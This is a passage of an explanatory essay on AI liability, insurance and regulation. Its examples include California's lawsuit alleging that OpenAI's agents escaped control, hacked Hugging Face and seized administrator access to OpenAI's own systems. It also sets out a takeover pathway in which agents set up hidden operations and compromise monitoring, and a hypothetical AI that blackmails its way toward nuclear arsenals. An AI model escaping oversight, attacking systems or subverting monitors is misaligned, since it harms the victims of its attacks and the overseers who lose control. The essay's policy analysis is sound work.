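California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the main lawsuit over the attack, suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on allegations that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate ones, not on Hugging Face's losses. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

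The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a whole community shares. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled out the company over a challenge every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A week after the filing, Bonta was defending the suit in his newsletter, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court had not ruled on the claims by then.

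The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. The attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation by each organisation, the penalties for 80 would total $400,000. A court might instead count each customer OpenAI misled as a violation, which could make the total far larger. The court orders and the loss of profits could matter much more to OpenAI than the penalties.

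If California's account is accurate, the attack is not a great example of why AI needs strict liability, because ordinary negligence law already covers carelessness like missing weeks of warning signs. Hugging Face could try to prove negligence, but it would normally recover only its own losses, which are small next to what OpenAI spends on AI. Hanson's multiplier would therefore make more difference here than strict liability.

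### Would developers hide their failures?

The same multiplier gives developers a strong reason to conceal incidents. A commenter on Hanson's blog asked what a company should do if it catches its AI trying to escape and seize control of weapons. Under the rule, the company could be ruined if it admitted what had happened.

One reply was that companies would want to prevent undetected near misses because doing so also prevents detected ones. When a developer decides how closely to monitor an AI, it doesn't know which failures outsiders will notice, so it has to guard against all of them. This is a good argument that developers would take precautions, but it doesn't show that they would disclose a failure afterward, when they know what they could save by staying silent.

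Hanson's requirement that someone be hurt makes it harder for a developer to keep an incident quiet, because victims often notice. But they may not know whom to sue. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model had powered them. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, so OpenAI's role might have come out anyway. But a company facing a $240 million bill would have been more tempted to wait and see whether it was identified.

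Concealment is already a concern without any such bill. Xinhua reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI calls its response to the attack extensive and transparent, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published.

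Readers of Hanson's blog suggested paying people to reveal what companies hide. One recommended Hanson's own plan for criminal law, "fine-insured bounties", in which private investigators who prove a crime collect a reward and the offender's insurer pays the fine. Another suggested an employee could bet against the company's shares and then leak the news. American insider-trading law would generally forbid that, so an official reward for whistleblowers seems more practical. The reward money could come from the part of the damages that Hanson doesn't want victims to keep.

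It might also help if legislatures lowered the penalties for companies that report an accident before anyone else finds out. One reader proposed a similar discount, halving the damages for companies that had passed an outside safety audit. The discount for reporting would have to be large, though, if a company thought it had a good chance of hiding the accident. With a 75% chance of hiding it, the company would pay on average a quarter of the full penalty by staying silent, compared with half by reporting it at a 50% discount.

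### Failures that hurt nobody

Hanson's rule would give a developer no reason to prevent an AI failure that hurts nobody, though the developer could also report the failure honestly without paying damages. Peter McCluskey, who wrote the LessWrong post on foom liability, imagined an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals and releases scandalous evidence about influential people who had warned about AI. Someone then shuts it down, without any clear harm to innocent people. McCluskey thought a failure like this should carry a very large penalty, but Hanson's rule would impose none if nobody was hurt.

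In practice, somebody would probably have a claim, because an intrusion into someone else's computers nearly always costs the owner something. Governments would have to spend heavily to secure their weapons again, much as Hugging Face had to rebuild its systems after an attack that did little lasting damage. The fixed sum M and the multiplier would turn even a small loss into a large award.

The gap is more serious for failures that stay inside the developer. California alleges that groups of OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. If such an attack harms only OpenAI, it creates no liability under Hanson's rule. The takeover that worries Cotra would start inside the AI company. Agents would first set up a hidden operation on its computers, then compromise its monitoring and bring in newer models as the company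 handed more of its work to AI. In August 2026 she thought agents would probably be able to take the first step within six months. For most of that process, there might be no outside victim.

Companies have their own reasons to prevent an AI takeover, since nobody wants to lose control of their own business. But they would bear only a small part of the harm, which is why Hanson wanted extra liability. A legislature could also impose fines for losing control of an AI, whether or not anyone was hurt. One LessWrong commenter doubted that near misses without victims could create liability, but noted that governments already handle some such risks through regulatory fines. These failures would be hard to discover, because the only witnesses might be the company's own staff and its AI systems.

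## Could anyone insure the losses, and would requiring insurance amount to a ban?

Bankruptcy limits what a developer can lose, however large the award against it. A commenter on Filan's draft, *Why I like AI doom liability*, imagined a company that faces a coin flip between incurring a huge liability and tripling its value. If the company is worth $20 billion, its shareholders end up with either nothing or $60 billion, an average of $30 billion, so the gamble is worth taking for them whether the liability is $30 billion or $30 trillion.

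An insurance requirement makes such gambles more expensive. Suppose the same company wants to release a system with a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of damage. Without insurance, the shareholders' expected loss is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. If the company must carry $100 billion of cover, an insurer that accepts those odds will charge at least $1 billion, the full expected harm. An insurer that thinks the odds are worse will charge more or refuse. Insurers have little reason to be optimistic, because they get no share of the profits if the gamble pays off.

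This works only if the premium depends on how the developer behaves. If the company pays a $1 billion premium whatever precautions it takes, insurance makes it less careful, because it no longer has its own $20 billion at stake. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers try to limit it by inspecting clients, making them pay part of each loss and charging careless ones more.

### How much cover is there?

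Insurance also pays only up to the policy limit. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that the largest policies tended to top out around $10 billion, which would pay for about a thousand deaths at $10 million each. Cristian Trout finds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and that a company combining several can reach $20 billion at most, enough for 2,000 deaths. The $80 quadrillion value of everyone alive is four million times that $20 billion.

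Weil assumed in his paper that insurers could cover up to $1 trillion. This looks far too high, since Trout puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers, for every kind of risk they cover, at about $1.1 trillion. But Weil's proposal could work without knowing the ceiling in advance, because he would start with a low one and let developers prove that they can buy more coverage. Compensatory damages would deal with risks below the proven amount, and punitive damages with risks above it.

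For AI, insurers offer much less than $20 billion. Munich Re and several startups sell separate AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. AI Central's *The coverage gap*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thought the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. He was more worried about a fault in one widely used model that harms thousands of businesses at once. Insurers can normally pay one client's claim with other clients' premiums, but that fails when all the clients have claims at the same time.

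Many insurers are trying to keep such losses out of their ordinary policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for most American commercial insurers, published forms that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. LaPorte (2026) reports in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that insurers in all 50 states had won approval for AI exclusions by July. But most policies still don't mention AI, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, so it is unclear which claims insurers will pay.

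These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, so they are weaker evidence of what a leading developer could buy. But Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely ways an AI could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

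Most of the damages under Hanson's rule are punitive, which creates another problem. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, does not let insurers pay punitive damages, on the theory that wrongdoers should bear the punishment themselves. A developer there could buy cover for the $5 million of harm in the earlier examples but not for the other $3.835 billion. A legislature that wanted insurers to price foom-like accidents would have to change this restriction too.

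### What if the developer is worth a trillion dollars?

The largest developers can now pay far more than any insurer would. When investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability might well bankrupt it, but he concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive one. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand even before it went public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). After its first day of trading in November 2026, it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press.

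But a company cannot pay victims with its market value. If one of Anthropic's models killed thousands of people while resisting shutdown, investors would expect lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps a government order to stop. The shares would collapse just when the company needed to sell more of them. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Anthropic has also committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, some of it payable regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other debts. Victims would have to compete with those creditors for the company's cash.

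A rule that lets rich developers insure themselves should therefore count only money that would still be there after an accident, such as cash in a trust. Even then, $20 billion of outside insurance would add little to what the richest developers could pay. The main reason to require them to buy it is that an outside insurer would have to examine the risk and price it.

### Do insurers make their clients safer?

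Trout examines when the benefits of this outside scrutiny outweigh the harm from moral hazard. Insurers in other industries have enforced safety codes, audited clients, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. They have also charged too little to win customers, and encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information.

He expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. Developers already have a commercial reason to fix everyday failures, because customers leave if a chatbot keeps making things up. They gain much less from preventing a disaster that may never happen, especially while racing their competitors. Safety research is also expensive, and one company's discoveries benefit its rivals.

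Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run OpenAI and xAI, would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, a law that only makes developers prove they can pay will achieve little, and the insurer has to be willing and able to change what developers do.

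Trout wants to require only a few major developers to insure, and only against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a single specialised insurer that they own together. They could not use a "pure captive", an insurer that belongs entirely to the company it covers. Joint ownership would give each developer a stake in its rivals' safety, since it would help pay for their accidents. A single insurer also can't lose clients to a competitor that scrutinises them less.

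Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the answer, although the company did not fund the study. His evidence comes from economic theory and cases in other industries, because nobody has yet imposed such a requirement on AI developers. Insurers also know least about catastrophes. A car insurer learns from thousands of crashes a year, while an insurer of AI takeovers would have to rely on near misses and tests.

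Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent, and it isn't very encouraging. In the 2010s, traditional insurers discovered that their policies covered hacking losses they had never included in their premiums. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers who manage the response to a breach often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because a court might make the client hand over the report. The insurer then learns less from the claim. Schwarcz and Wolff argued in 2025, based on this history, that liability and insurance can do only so much to make AI safe.

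Insurers did become stricter after heavy ransomware losses around 2020, and many began to require basic protections such as multi-factor login before they would sell a policy. This was an improvement, but it came after the losses, and security experts already recommended these measures. Developers don't yet have an equivalent list for preventing a takeover. Some newer firms hope to monitor clients more closely. Harbor, a startup that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor every AI agent a client runs, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

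### The state as insurer

Governments already back private insurers that cover terrorism and nuclear accidents. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which developers above a certain computing threshold would have to pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk of disasters too large for private insurance. Trout contrasts this with the American nuclear scheme, which based its fees on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run the plant more carefully.

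The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be, then survey experts, including the developers, on how likely it was. Developers would want to give low answers. To counter this, Trout would use the "Bayesian Truth Serum", a scoring method in which respondents give their own answer and predict everyone else's. They earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect 10% of the group to put a risk at one in a thousand, but 30% do, that answer earns a bonus. Honesty is a respondent's best strategy if most of the others are honest, so Trout would make sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

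The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would add more to those with many supporters. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing, but if four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

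This plan has an important advantage over foom liability, because developers would pay even if no near miss ever happened. But Trout acknowledges that the fee is in effect a tax on risk. The plan isn't really insurance against extinction, since the government couldn't pay for that either. Like Weil's formula, the fee depends heavily on estimates of the risk of extinction. The scoring method can encourage experts to say what they believe, but it can't be used to check whether they are right.

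### Would it be a ban?

McCluskey first thought that requiring insurance would nearly amount to a ban, but after more thought, in June 2023, he called foom liability a modest improvement over any likely pause or ban. He wanted the most ambitious developers worldwide to carry insurance for roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damages.

He thought insurers and developers with money at stake would study the risks more carefully than politicians or committees would. He also thought liability was less likely to protect established companies or stifle good technologies forever. He guessed that liability would provide only a tenth of the ideal incentive, because extinction is uninsurable. But he wasn't very worried that DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would train a system it believed had a 5% chance of killing everyone. He worried more about an overconfident lab whose insurer saw a 5% chance of a minor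 war, when the real danger was extinction. Such a lab might still respond to the price its insurer charged.

McCluskey gave probabilities for what would happen if countries agreed to require strict liability for foom-like accidents, but he called them vague intuitions.

| Outcome | Probability | What he imagined |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers refuse to sell cover, and courts keep raising damages |
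| Leaky ban | 55% | Large projects wait one to five years, while some startups avoid the rule |
| Well-judged delay | 10% | Development slows by a year or two and safety research increases |
| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can afford cover |
| No real effect | 20% | Companies go ahead regardless of the cost |

By these numbers, the requirement had a 60% chance of becoming some kind of ban. McCluskey put the chance of an important safety benefit at 5%, but considered that a lot given how precarious the situation looked. His judgment is hard to assess because he didn't estimate the chance that the policy would make things worse. In the most likely outcome, he expected more reckless developers to gain ground and was unsure whether the world would end up safer.

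In 2026, the answer depends on who may provide the cover. If developers had to buy $10 billion of cover from outside insurers tomorrow, probably none could, since that is 200 times the largest of the new AI policies. The rule would be a ban until insurers offered that much. If developers could use their own money, Anthropic could set aside even $100 billion, though it would badly strain the company, while most startups could not find $10 billion. The result would be something like McCluskey's oligopoly. A compromise would require each developer to buy whatever outside cover is available and hold the rest in cash, so that an insurer at least examines every project.

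### Problems a ban would share

Any such law has to define which projects it covers. McCluskey compared the problem to the rules on taxis and hotels, which Uber and Airbnb got around by not fitting the definitions. A startup might likewise build dangerous AI that falls outside the legal definition. A ban needs the same definition, and a mistake in it matters more because a developer covered by mistake can't buy insurance and continue.

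Both policies also need international agreement. Anthropic made this a condition when it suggested in June 2026 that a slowdown might benefit the world, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Insurance creates a further loophole, since some countries might license insurers that collect premiums but could never pay a large claim. A ban avoids this loophole, although a country can still pretend to enforce it. McCluskey also feared that China would see either restriction as an attempt to keep it out of the AI revolution, which could increase the pressure on it to blockade Taiwan.

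Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder problem for liability. Their developers cannot monitor or shut down the copies, and McCluskey thought such models might attract reckless users who make them more agentic. Filan thinks a liability regime without changes would probably make releasing large, leading models this way uneconomic. He isn't sure whether that would be good, because open models also help people study AI and perhaps make it safer. A temporary pause on training would restrict open releases less, since developers could still release the models they already had. Under either policy, developers could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

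The public would lose more than the benefits of open models. If discoveries help many people who never pay for them, developers who must pay for all the harm they cause but collect only part of the benefit will do too little research. Filan knows of no principled solution to this problem. But it is a weak reason to prefer a ban, which would also stop projects whose benefits clearly exceed their risks.

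A ban has a clear advantage over liability for state-run projects. In the United States, people can generally sue the government only if it consents, and a government doesn't try to maximise profit, so damages may not change its behaviour much. Filan adds that liability would make private AI development relatively more expensive and might push the work towards the government. A treaty that banned certain projects could apply to governments directly, although other countries would have to find ways to check for secret projects.

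### The law in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to require developers of the most advanced models to insure against catastrophe, or to hold them strictly liable for harm in general. The European Parliament came close to Hanson's combination in October 2020, when it asked the European Commission for a law making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. But its draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, so it would have done little about catastrophes. The Commission instead proposed a directive in 2022 that kept fault as the basis of liability, and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

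The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers AI software put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages or require insurance.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the attorney general sue those that didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which did not pass in 2025, was closer to strict liability. It would have made developers pay for some injuries to people who weren't using the model, even if the developer had taken great care. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh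 Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective ones.

American proposals on AI insurance can also have a different purpose. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a stronger insurance market so that businesses will adopt AI faster.
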